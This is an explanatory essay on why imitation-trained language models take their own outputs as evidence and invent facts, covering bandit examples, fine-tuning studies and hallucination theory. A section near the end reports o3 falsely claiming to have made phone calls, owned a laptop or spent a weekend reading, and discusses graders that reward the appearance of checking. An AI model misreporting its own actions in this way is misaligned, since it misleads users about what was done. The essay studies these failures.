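The interventional policy is simple to follow if the possible contexts and their probabilities are known. At each step, the program draws one context at random according to its current beliefs, acts as the expert would in that context, and updates its beliefs using only the result. Statisticians call this procedure *Thompson sampling*. Ortega and Braun proved that, under certain conditions, it eventually behaves like the right expert.

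Treating one's own actions as interventions prevents false conclusions, but learning this way can be slow because it doesn't involve planning how to gather evidence. Ortega and Braun describe a task that gives a reward only after a long unbroken run of the correct move, which is always A in one version of the task and always B in the other. Until the first reward arrives, the program has no evidence about which version it faces, so it picks A or B at random at every step. If the task requires ten correct moves in a row, the program will typically make more than a thousand moves before it succeeds, whereas a planner could identify the version by trying A ten times.

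The gap between the two policies depends on how much evidence comes from the expert's choices and how much from their outcomes. In the bandit, a failed pull raises the model's confidence in that arm only because the factor of 6 from the choice outweighs the factor of 1/3 from the failure. If the expert chose the best arm on fewer than three pulls in seven and divided the rest equally among the others, a failed pull would lower the model's confidence even under conditioning.

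Vuorio and colleagues varied both the expert and the machine from fully predictable to completely random. The conditional policy matched the expert only when the expert was more random than the machine. In this respect a good expert is more dangerous to imitate than a poor one, because the better the expert's choices track the hidden context, the more a model will mistakenly infer about that context from its own choices.

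### The second of four words

Ortega and colleagues apply the result to language with a sequence of four words. A user types the first word, $x_1$, the model writes the second, $x_2$, and the user types the third, $x_3$. The model then has to produce the fourth.

If people had written all three words, each of them would be evidence about the hidden context θ:

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, x_2, x_3) \propto P(\theta) \times P(x_1 \mid \theta) \times P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1) \times P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

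Since the model wrote the second word, the correct version is

$$P(\theta \mid x_1, do(x_2), x_3) \propto P(\theta) \times P(x_1 \mid \theta) \times P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

The correction drops $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$, the probability that an informed writer would have chosen the model's word. The word itself remains in the last factor because the meaning of the user's reply depends on it. It also affects the fourth word directly, for example through grammar. The model therefore still uses the word it wrote, but no longer counts its choice of that word as evidence about $\theta$.

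Ortega and Braun used the same structure in 2010, in a thought experiment about a statistician. She observes one data point, fits a model to it, and uses the model to simulate a second point. She would never add the simulated point to her data, since it came from her own model. But then she learns that the source of the data will use her simulated point to produce a third. She can't discard the second point, because the third depends on it. She has to keep it as a condition on the third point while giving it no weight as evidence, as the language model must do with its own words in the four-word example.

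### A fast-food menu

The 2021 paper *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food AI. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the AI says cheeseburgers. The customer objects that it's tacos, and the AI agrees. But when the customer repeats the question, the AI says cheeseburgers, and the customer has to correct it again. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to the model's own sentences entering its context as ordinary observations.

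We can check the explanation with invented numbers. Suppose a stand sells either cheeseburgers or tacos, and each is equally likely. The staff, who can see the menu, name the right dish 98% of the time. If a customer hears "cheeseburgers" but the stand sells tacos, there is a 90% chance that the customer objects that it's tacos. If the stand does sell cheeseburgers, there is still a 10% chance of that objection, perhaps because the customer misread the sign.

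A model trained on transcripts from many such stands now plays the staff member at a new one. It cannot see the menu, says "cheeseburgers" by chance, and hears the objection. If it conditions on its own answer, its belief in cheeseburgers is

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.1}{0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9} \approx 0.84$$

For a transcript with a real employee, this would be the right figure, because an employee who can see the menu is more reliable than a customer. But the model's answer was a guess, so the only evidence is the customer's objection. Removing the factors 0.98 and 0.02 leaves

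$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9} = 0.10$$

The first model would say "cheeseburgers" again about 83% of the time, and the second about 12% of the time.

The arithmetic therefore predicts a stubborn AI, but the AI in the imagined conversation gives way at once and then relapses. Under exact conditioning, its statement that tacos are on the menu would also count as evidence. That statement would cancel the earlier one about cheeseburgers, and the customer's correction would then make tacos more likely. The relapse needs some further explanation, such as a model that copies its earlier answer when it sees the same question again. The conversation best illustrates self-delusion at its first step, where the model treats a sentence it drew at random as evidence that cheeseburgers are on the menu.

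### Why more human text does not help

None of these errors comes from poor prediction. In the training texts, someone with access to the hidden context wrote the earlier words, so those words are real evidence about it, and a model that ignored them would predict worse. A model with the lowest possible loss on the expert's recordings therefore follows the conditional policy exactly, and improving a model's predictions brings it closer to that policy and its mistakes.

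Vuorio and colleagues tested this on the five-armed bandit. They trained a neural network with a memory to clone the expert, and generated new demonstrations for every update so that it would not run short of data. Training lasted for 5,000 updates, each using 100 episodes of 100 pulls. The network closely matched the true conditional policy when it predicted the expert's own pulls, as it should. It still matched that policy when it chose the pulls itself, and performed much worse than the expert.

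Vuorio and colleagues found a similar failure in three simulated control tasks. In one, a spacecraft had to land on the moon, and only the expert knew which of two controls fired the left engine and which the right. An imitator trained without this knowledge did much worse than an otherwise identical one that had it. The researchers had deliberately made the tasks somewhat random, which makes an imitator likely to rely more on the expert's actions as evidence than on the spacecraft's movements. The results therefore show that the failure can occur in more complex settings, but not how common it is.

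Ortega and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence, including those the model gets into by itself. In the bandit, some of the expert's recordings open with two failed pulls of arm 3. Arm 3 is the best arm in half of those recordings, because an expert who goes back to a losing arm usually has a reason. If a model pulls arm 3 twice by chance and loses both times, the sequence looks the same, but the probability that arm 3 is best is only 1/37. More recordings would only make the estimate of one half more precise. The two-box example shows the problem more clearly, because the expert's recordings would never contain a frog, however many were collected.

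Different data could help. Ortega and colleagues base their proposed training method on an expert's judgement of what to do next after the model has made its own choice. Adding text that models have written could make matters worse, because a model's guess about cheeseburgers, once posted online, looks just like a report from someone who has read the menu. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output enters a web corpus and the model trains on it, the training will confirm the model's existing biases.

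## When is a model right to take its own words as evidence?

A model that uses its own words as evidence isn't always making a mistake. Whether it is one depends on the order of causes, as in the two-box problem of Ortega and colleagues, where the prize may be in place before the choice or go into whichever box is chosen. With a for the action and θ for the hidden fact, the two cases are

$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta) \quad \text{if } \theta \text{ comes first}$$

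$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta \mid a) \quad \text{if } a \text{ comes first and fixes } \theta$$

In the second case, intervening and conditioning give the same result, so a model that conditions on its own action makes no error. Both cases occur in text, and sometimes the same word can be an example of either.

### Settling a name and guessing one

When a model writing a story names a lighthouse keeper "Maxwell", that becomes the keeper's name, since the keeper had none before, and later sentences should stick to it. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that is asked about a research paper, doesn't know who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". The paper already had an author, and the guess doesn't change who that is. If the model goes on to describe Maxwell's other work, it is treating a guess as a fact. Esanu, in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, gives the similar example of a ChatGPT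 reference list that names Ludwig Wittgenstein as the author of *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, a book about him.

Programming has the same two cases. If a model defines a function with two arguments, it should pass two arguments whenever it calls that function. If it guesses that a function in someone else's library takes two arguments, the library's developers have already decided how many it takes.

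Sometimes a word seems to report an earlier fact but actually creates it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, considers a user who asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several rounds later, the user asks for the number. If the model always picks its most likely token until that last question, every repetition of the game reaches the same state. If the final answer is then sampled at random, it may be 7 in one game and 4 in another. No particular number can have been fixed beforehand, so the answer itself sets the number.

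*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar point about the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and keeps to it, while a model effectively keeps open every object that fits its answers so far. If the model answers "yes" to "Is it alive?", it is right to rule out hammers. But if the user has hidden a real object under a cloth and the model is guessing the answers, its "yes" doesn't rule anything out.

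### The coherence objection

The hidden context θ includes the writer's intentions as well as facts. If a model treated all its own words as interventions with respect to all of θ, it could not use them to infer what kind of text it was writing, so it could start a letter of condolence and continue it as a letter of complaint.

The artificial encyclopedia by Andreas shows how serious this would be. Its three types of author, who believe set A, set B or both, are equally common. Assume that the sets don't overlap and that authors who believe both draw equally from each. About two thirds of the human articles then stay within one set. A model that learned nothing from its own statements would choose between the sets afresh each time, with a probability of 1/2 for each. All ten statements in an article would come from the same set with a probability of

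$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{512}$$

or about 0.2%. Nearly every article would mix the two sets of beliefs, which most of the authors never do.

Real text would not become so incoherent, because each word would still directly affect the next and keep the text grammatical. Some intentions also form after the words that prompt them. *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (2023) proposes a model of writing in which each new intention depends on all the earlier messages and intentions, and on an overall context that keeps the text coherent. Intervening on a message leaves its influence on later intentions intact. But the overall context comes before every message, so the language model could no longer infer it from what it had written. The text might then drift off its subject even if each paragraph followed from the one before.

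### Choices of the writer and facts of the world

The objection suggests that a model should condition on its own words when inferring anything the writer chooses, and treat them as interventions when inferring facts about the world. Ortega and colleagues don't state this rule, but it follows from their remark about the order of causes. A human writer usually has an intention before writing. When a model starts a text without one, the words come first and settle what kind of text it is, so conditioning is correct. Facts about the world come before the words in both cases.

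A single sentence often involves both:

| The model writes | What the words settle | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| "Maxwell trimmed the lamp", in a story | The keeper's name | How lighthouse lamps work |
| "3597", to start a line in a list of prime products | Which number the line is about | The number's prime factors |
| "I was so sorry to hear your news", in a letter | The letter's tone | Whether anything bad has happened |
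| "What a wonderful evening!", in a restaurant review | The review's tone | How the soup tasted |

The last row shows why the rule is hard to apply. A reviewer chooses the tone, but that choice depends on the food. Suppose half of all soups are good, and reviewers open warmly after 90% of good soups and 10% of bad ones. In human reviews, a warm opening then raises the probability that the soup was good from 50% to 90%. A model that opens warmly by chance should keep the warm tone but leave that probability at 50%. To do this, it would need to know how a reviewer writes warmly about a soup they haven't tasted, and real reviews offer few examples.

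Whether a model is right to take its own words as evidence also depends on the role it is playing. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's own previous turn and measured how this changed the odds of "Yes" to the second question. In the main version, Armstrong prompted the models to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. This adult has no opinions until the model supplies them, so the first answer can rightly influence the second. But when an assistant answers the same questions for someone who wants to learn about chess, its first answer is not new evidence about the game. Showing that one answer influences the next is therefore not enough to establish self-delusion.

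The writer's skill doesn't fit neatly into either category. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then imitates the ones who won. Wins that start with a heart make up 1/4 of all the random games, and wins that start with a diamond make up 1/8, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time.

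This is a mistake, because after a first diamond the model would continue to imitate winners, choose two more diamonds and win every time. A first diamond is a bad sign from a random player, but this model doesn't play the later rounds at random. Douglas and colleagues call the error *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model is wrong about how it will behave, not about the outside world or a choice that it could settle with a word.

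### A passage sampled from start to finish

A model that conditions on everything it has written reproduces human text exactly, provided that its predictions are perfect and it samples from its full probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole passage:

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid \theta)$$

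The right-hand side describes picking a human writer at random, with whatever that writer knows, and asking for a text. The model's passages therefore have the same frequencies as human ones. In the two-box problem, the model would write "box 1, prize" half the time and "box 2, prize" the other half, as in the expert's records. If it intervened on its choice, it would write about a frog in half of its records, although the expert's contain none. Conditioning is correct when the task is to write more records like the expert's. To predict what is in a real box, the model should intervene instead.

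The generated passages differ from human ones only in their connection to the facts. For a text x and a fact f,

$$\text{human writer: } P(f)\,P(x \mid f) \qquad\qquad \text{model without access to } f\text{: } P(f)\,P(x)$$

Suppose biographers' grandmothers were equally likely to be born in any of 20 years. Each year would appear 5% of the time in both human and generated biographies. The biographers would always be right, while the model would be right 5% of the time.

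This result conflicts with Esanu's suggestion that self-delusion pushes a model's language further and further from human language, especially if developers retrain it on its own output. If a perfect model were retrained on an unlimited supply of its own uninterrupted text, it would learn the same distribution again. Any drift would have to come from something else, such as imperfect learning or training on conversations in which outside input interrupted the model's text.

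A model does no harm by taking its own words as evidence until an outside fact arrives or a reader relies on the passage. When it writes both sides of a conversation at a fast-food stand, the dialogue is as coherent as a real one. The trouble starts when a real customer objects, and a search result or an error message from a program can cause the same problem.

A reader can be misled without any interruption. Suppose that cheeseburger stands have a grill, taco stands have a tortilla press, and a model has to name the dish and equipment of a stand that is equally likely to be either type. If the model conditions on its own words, the two details always match, so both are right half the time and both are wrong otherwise. If it intervenes, both are right a quarter of the time, both are wrong a quarter of the time, and only one is right the rest of the time. On average, one of the two details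 is right under either method. But a reader might be suspicious of tacos and a burger grill, whereas two false details that match seem to confirm each other.

### When the prompt reveals the hidden context

Conditioning and intervening give the same result if the prompt fully reveals the hidden context, because the model's words then add no information about it. If the prompt only makes one possibility very likely, the model can still mistake its own words for evidence. In the earlier fast-food example, employees were right 98% of the time. The model said "cheeseburgers" in half of all conversations, and conditioning on that word raised its probability of cheeseburgers from 50% to 98%.

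Now suppose the prompt includes a photo caption that makes tacos 99% likely. The model says "cheeseburgers" in only about 3% of conversations, but when it does, the odds of cheeseburgers rise from 1:99 to 49:99, a probability of about 33%. The error is now much rarer, but it can still be large.

Feedback can also reveal the context if it relates to the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues expect large errors when a hidden variable always affects the expert's actions but affects the outcomes only in some situations. For example, a guessed birth year can shape every chapter of a biography, while few of the user's comments relate to it.

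### How strong the feedback has to be

The five-armed bandit allows an exact calculation. Let r be the number of times likelier the expert is to pull an arm when it is the best one than when it isn't. The expert in the earlier example has an r of 6. Suppose that the model repeatedly pulls a wrong arm and conditions on its own choices. As before, each pull multiplies the odds of that arm against the truly best one by r, a win triples them and a loss cuts them to a third. A wrong arm wins one pull in four, so four typical pulls multiply the odds by

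$$r^4 \times 3 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \frac{r^4}{9}$$

The false belief grows when this is greater than 1, which means that r is greater than √3, or about 1.73.

| r | How often the expert pulls the best arm | Effect of four typical pulls on the false odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Divided by 9 |
| 1.73 | 30% | No change |
| 3 | 43% | Multiplied by 9 |
| 6 | 60% | Multiplied by 144 |

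The model's repeated mistakes start to reinforce themselves once an expert finds the best arm just over 30% of the time, which is not far above the 20% expected from choosing at random.

A model that samples its actions also pulls other arms, which helps correct it. When it is almost certain that a wrong arm is best, it pulls that arm r times for each pull of the truly best arm. Over those r + 1 pulls, its choices multiply the odds it gives the wrong arm by $r^{r-1}$, and the payouts typically divide those odds by $(\sqrt{3})^{r+1}$. These effects balance at r = 3, where both equal 9. When r is between 1.73 and 3, repeating the wrong arm strengthens the false belief, but the other pulls eventually undo it. When r is above 3, the false belief sustains itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues found sharp transitions between success and failure in simulations of a similar bandit (*Sequence Model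 Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, 2022).

The value 3 is also the strength of the payouts as evidence, since a win is three times as likely from the best arm as from any other. The false belief therefore lasts when the expert's choices are stronger evidence than the feedback. Factual statements often meet this condition. The employees at the food stand were 49 times as likely to say "cheeseburgers" when it was true, while the customer's objection was only 9 times as likely when the stand sold tacos. A photograph of the menu could be strong enough evidence to outweigh the model's guess.

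Repetition is weaker evidence in conversation than in the bandit. In the bandit, the expert makes a fresh choice on every pull, so each choice is new evidence. An employee who has just said "cheeseburgers" will probably say it again whether or not it was true the first time, so a model that predicts employees accurately will give the second mention much less weight than the first.

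## Does imitating better-informed writers teach a model to make things up?

A model that makes up a birth year for someone's unrecorded grandmother has made a mistake even before self-delusion begins, because it has stated a guess the way a biographer states a known fact.

### A guess in the form of a known fact

The AI researcher Leo Gao argued in 2021 that behavioural cloning produces such guesses whenever the expert knew more than the model does. Suppose a travel agent's regular customers write "Book me the usual hotel." In 95% of cases she has the customer's file and books the right hotel without asking. In the other 5% the file is missing, so she asks which hotel they mean. The ten hotels are equally popular, and the transcripts the model learns from contain the messages but not the files.

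A model that perfectly learns these transcripts averages over what the file might contain, so it gives each hotel a probability of 9.5% and the question a probability of 5%.

Gao's key observation is that a reply can be drawn from this distribution in two ways. A language model draws it directly. The alternative is to pick the contents of the file at random and then reply as someone would who had really seen them. Any given reply has the same probability under both methods, so the model behaves exactly as if it had made up a file at random and then acted with the confidence of an agent who had read the real one.

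In this example the model asks 5% of the time, books the right hotel 9.5% of the time and books a wrong one 85.5% of the time. A new employee without access to the files would ask every customer. The model asks too rarely because it has learned to ask as often as the agent lacked information, and the model lacks information much more often. If it always picked the most likely token, it would never ask, because 95% of the agent's replies open with a booking.

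The interventional policy would book a hotel just as confidently, and would only be better at changing its mind after the customer complained.

In principle, a developer could prevent the guess by putting everything the agent knew into the prompt. Gao thought this impractical because people leave so much of what they know unstated in an ordinary exchange, and the model gives no sign when information is missing. If the developer supplies the hotel's name but forgets that the customer needs a ground-floor room, the model simply picks a floor.

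A model can also have information that the person it imitates lacks. If the agent has to ask customers which airport is nearest to Lyon, the model will ask too, even if it already has the answer, and may then choose a flight no better than hers. Gao considered this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and can lead developers to underestimate the model. One model can have both problems in different subjects.

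This problem can arise even when the expert and the model have the same information. Suppose an accountant multiplies two-digit numbers in her head and uses a calculator for longer ones. A model that imitates her but is worse at mental arithmetic will still use the calculator only as often as she did.

For a perfect predictor that samples its replies, this follows from simple arithmetic. Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models because greater ability doesn't change what the loss rewards. How much it matters in practice depends on how much more the writer knows than the model. Other documents in the training data can narrow that gap, and some writers admit when they are unsure. The hotel example is extreme because the model never has the file and the agent nearly always does.

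### Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar idea to supervised fine-tuning. According to The Decoder's summary, he described a pre-trained model as containing a network of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. If the fine-tuning data include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the model already has the answer, it learns to answer from the facts it has. But if the data include a question about the title of the Han Solo film, and *Solo* wasn't in the pre-training data, the model learns to answer without having the relevant fact. The people who write the answers can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has.

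Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorize that question and answer, which does little harm. Or it may generalize, which is normally the aim of fine-tuning, and learn to make up answers. Copying a stronger model's answers carries the same risk, since the two models know different things. It can also teach the weaker model to reply "I don't know" to questions it could have answered.

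Gao described a model that reproduces the average behaviour of its experts. Schulman and Goldberg go further and predict that a modest number of examples will change how the model handles questions outside those examples.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the supervised models made things up less often than those that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The second objection was that fine-tuning usually updates all of a model's weights, so training on the *Solo* question should store the fact in those weights without teaching the model anything dishonest.

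### What happens when a model learns new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the conjecture, citing both Gao and Schulman for it. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. If it never produced the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

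The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and their presence made almost no difference. The damage appeared with longer training, as the model did learn them. These are the percentages of correct answers from a model that trained only on unknown facts:

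| Test questions, by the model's answers before fine-tuning | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Right only when sampling at random | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Never right | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| All questions | 37.5 | 25.8 |

The first row answers the second objection to Goldberg. The model did store the new facts, and it lost access to many old ones while doing so. Across all the training sets, a straight line fitted the results well:

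$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \times (\text{share known and learned}) - 8.3 \times (\text{share unknown and learned})$$

The shares are fractions of the whole training set. The formula gives an accuracy of about 44% for a model that has learned only known facts, and about 29% for one that has learned only unknown facts. A similar but weaker pattern held for seven kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning where a place is located could cause a wrong answer about who founded a company.

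Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set of half known and half unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. The replacement therefore cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 43% to about 36%.

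This experiment comes closest to testing Schulman's idea, because it changed only how the demonstrator responded to questions beyond the model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues mention a related finding by Kang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models gave responses to unfamiliar questions that were much like the responses to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. So if the data contain confident answers to such questions, the model gives confident answers too.

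### A bad habit or interference between memories

The table above shows a model getting questions wrong that it used to get right. A newly learned habit of inventing answers would have this effect, but so would ordinary forgetting, which weakens the table as evidence for Schulman's claim. Later studies have tried to separate the two causes.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small model about 2,000 of them through further pre-training, and kept half of those for testing. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the known people, but replaced one kind of fact, such as university, with facts about the unknown people. Accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half. Even a small amount of new material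 greatly reduced accuracy if all the examples of that kind were unfamiliar.

The researchers measured the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Training on unknown people reduced the attention to the person's name, so the answer depended more on the rest of the question. Penalizing changes in attention during training reduced errors on that kind of fact and on real-world questions.

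The damage also spread to other tasks, especially those with similar wording. Accuracy fell by about 26% on the task that had contained unknown people, by 17–19% on tasks with similar wording, and by 6–7% on tasks with different wording. Whether a task had the same meaning as the original made little difference.

A further result suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the old facts. When Dang and colleagues ended training with a batch of questions about known people, making up 20% of the data, accuracy nearly returned to that of a model trained only on known people. The test questions were about people who were not in that batch, so the batch could hardly have retaught the model erased facts about them. The result fits a habit of answering from the form of a question without using the name in it, which is close to what Schulman predicted.

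*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports a different explanation. After a model learned that the invented city "Bergadena" is in Greece, it started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when the model learned many new facts of that type. The model knew nothing about either place beforehand, so both kinds of fact should have done equal harm if it were only learning to answer without knowledge. The paper attributes the errors to interference between new facts and similar stored ones. *Self-distillation*, which uses the model's own earlier predictions as part of the training target, reduced these errors.

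*Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found the same basic effect beyond short questions, both in long answers and at the level of single claims within instruction data. *PRISM* (2026) says that imitation pushes models to confidently reproduce what they don't reliably know. It also cites work in which training on facts a model had stored poorly made it ignore the subject of a question and give a generic, plausible answer.

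These findings are compatible if they concern different questions. On questions the model can't answer, it imitates the demonstrator's response, as the "I don't know" experiment showed. On questions it could once answer, the Milan result makes interference the better explanation for at least part of the accuracy loss, and interference doesn't depend on what the demonstrator knew. Most of the published accuracy losses are on questions the model could once answer, so they support Gao and Schulman less than they first appear to.

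### Phone calls that nobody made

Gao's argument also applies to claims about experiences. People who write "I phoned the café and they're open until four" have usually phoned the café, but a model that imitates them can write the same sentence without having phoned anyone.

Many users saw claims like this from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by thezvi, collects several. When one user asked for somewhere to eat oatmeal, o3 claimed to have confirmed details through multiple phone calls, all within eight seconds. When another asked for sources on the chances of alternate candidates for a Fulbright scholarship, it cited private chats and in-person question sessions. The research lab Transluce reported a case of o3 claiming to have a laptop. Another user said that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents it had read in 36 seconds.

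The claim about the weekend is the best evidence for imitation, because a person who had read the same documents might truthfully write it. Nobody would believe it from a model, and it doesn't make the answer more impressive. The claims about phone calls are less clear evidence, because they make an answer look well researched. OpenAI's documentation for o3 describes large-scale reinforcement learning and the use of tools such as web browsing. If a grader in such training rewarded answers that appeared to rest on careful checking, and couldn't tell whether the checking had happened, the model could have learned to claim it. Commentators disagreed about which explanation mattered more.

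Gao's derivation doesn't quite fit these cases either. The travel-agent model can't see the file, whereas a chatbot's prompt often lists its tools, and a telephone is not among them. A perfect predictor of truthful text written by a program in that position would never mention a call. But until recently almost nobody had written such text, so the model has mostly learned from people who could make calls. Imitation still explains where the sentence comes from, but the problem is more a lack of suitable examples than facts hidden from the model.

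### Errors from the statistics of rare facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain invented facts without appealing to hidden context. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its three answers were "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn.

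Their central idea is that avoiding false statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we label a statement "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Write $err_{iiv}$ for the proportion of the test it gets wrong, |V| for the number of valid statements, and *err* for how often the model produces an error when it writes. Then

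$$err \geq 2 \times err_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

To prove this, suppose the model labels a fraction a of the possible errors as valid. Each of these errors has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a fraction a of the model's output. Suppose also that valid statements making up a fraction b of the training text fall below that threshold. If the model is well calibrated, about a fraction b of its output falls below the threshold too. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output there, so the rest must be errors. Errors above and below the threshold therefore make up at least about a + b − |V|/|E| of the output, where a + b is twice the test's error rate because each half of the test counts for 50%.

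The term δ measures how far the model is from that calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual loss pushes δ towards zero, because if δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss.

For birthdays, the subtracted ratio is only 2/364, because there are two valid responses (the true date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the true date from the others, so the test is nearly impossible and the model will almost certainly be wrong whenever it names a date.

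How many birthdays will it never have seen? Alan Turing found a way to estimate this kind of quantity. If 20% of the examples in a large sample concern something that occurs only once in it, then about 20% of future examples will concern something that never occurred in it. The facts that appear once can be memorized, but their number shows roughly how much remains unseen. With sr for this *singleton rate* and N for the number of training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability, for birthdays,

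$$err \geq sr - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is at least 18% with a hundred million examples. With one million examples, it is only about 8%, because the third term is still large.

Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that rarity doesn't cause. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and got it right, so they attribute the mistake to a poor model. Hidden context can't explain it, because the question contained everything the model needed, but Gao's remark about mental arithmetic can explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered without counting.

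### Grades that reward guessing

Errors of this kind are avoidable. For example, a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents a birthday. Kalai and colleagues therefore need a second argument to explain why models still make things up after later training, and they point to how developers grade models. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

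They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same 10% guess has an expected score of −8. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala argues that current grading destroys the calibration that pre-training produces. OpenAI had found that pre-trained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

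Gao's description of cloning as badly calibrated is compatible with good calibration before grading, because Gao was referring to how confident the model's statements are, not to its probabilities. A model that gives each of ten hotels a probability of 9.5% has the right probabilities for what the agent will write. But the reply it then samples states flatly that the booking is made, which is far more confident than a one-in-ten guess deserves.

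### How to tell the explanations apart

Gao and Kalai's group describe nearly the same situation for unseen birthdays. In the theorem about rare facts, a writer either gives the correct date or replies "I don't know". A writer who gives a date must therefore know it, so better-informed writers are an unstated part of the statistical account. If writers answer 90% of the time, the model's best prediction for an unfamiliar name also puts 90% of the probability on giving a date, spread over 365 dates. The travel agent example has the same structure, with hotels instead of dates.

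Training on more data would separate the theorem's explanation from imitation. Each birthday question in the theorem has one correct answer, so a model could eventually see every person's date and stop making errors. But the true ending of "My grandmother was born in" depends on the writer, so more memoirs would not help. The proof counts every sentence in the training text as valid, whoever repeats it, so a model that repeats a writer's sentence about a grandmother, or "I phoned the café," makes no error by the proof's definition. If repeating facts in training makes invented facts rarer but not invented experiences, the theorem explains the invented facts and imitation explains the invented experiences.

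Another approach is to give the model every fact it needs. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) gave models lists of claims and told them to write biographies, summaries and other texts using only those claims. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the tasks where a model could leave claims out but not add any, even the best one added something unsupported in at least three texts out of ten. Rare facts can't be the cause, since the prompt contained all the facts required. A habit learned from writers who routinely used information beyond their instructions would produce this result, but so would carelessness with a long list.

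He and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, in part on preference pairs that bear on that habit. For some of the pairs, they removed claims from a prompt and had the model write a new answer from those that remained. They then taught it to prefer this answer to the original, which still contained the removed claims. The original is thus a deliberate example of text whose writer had information that the prompt lacks. On tasks that required every claim and nothing extra, the score rose from 69.1% to 91.0%. The gain can't all be attributed to the preference pairs, because the training also included a first stage of fine-tuning on well-supported answers.

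The effect of grading is easier to isolate, because base models have never been graded. They already invent birthdays, so the behaviour can't start with grading, and Kalai and colleagues don't claim that it does. To find out how much grading adds, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same demonstrations and penalize wrong answers in only one. For o3's claims about phone calls, a developer could compare versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. If imitation is responsible, the early version should already claim to have made calls and spent weekends reading. If grading is responsible, such claims should become more common during training, mostly where they make an answer look better checked, so claims about weekends should stay about as common as before.

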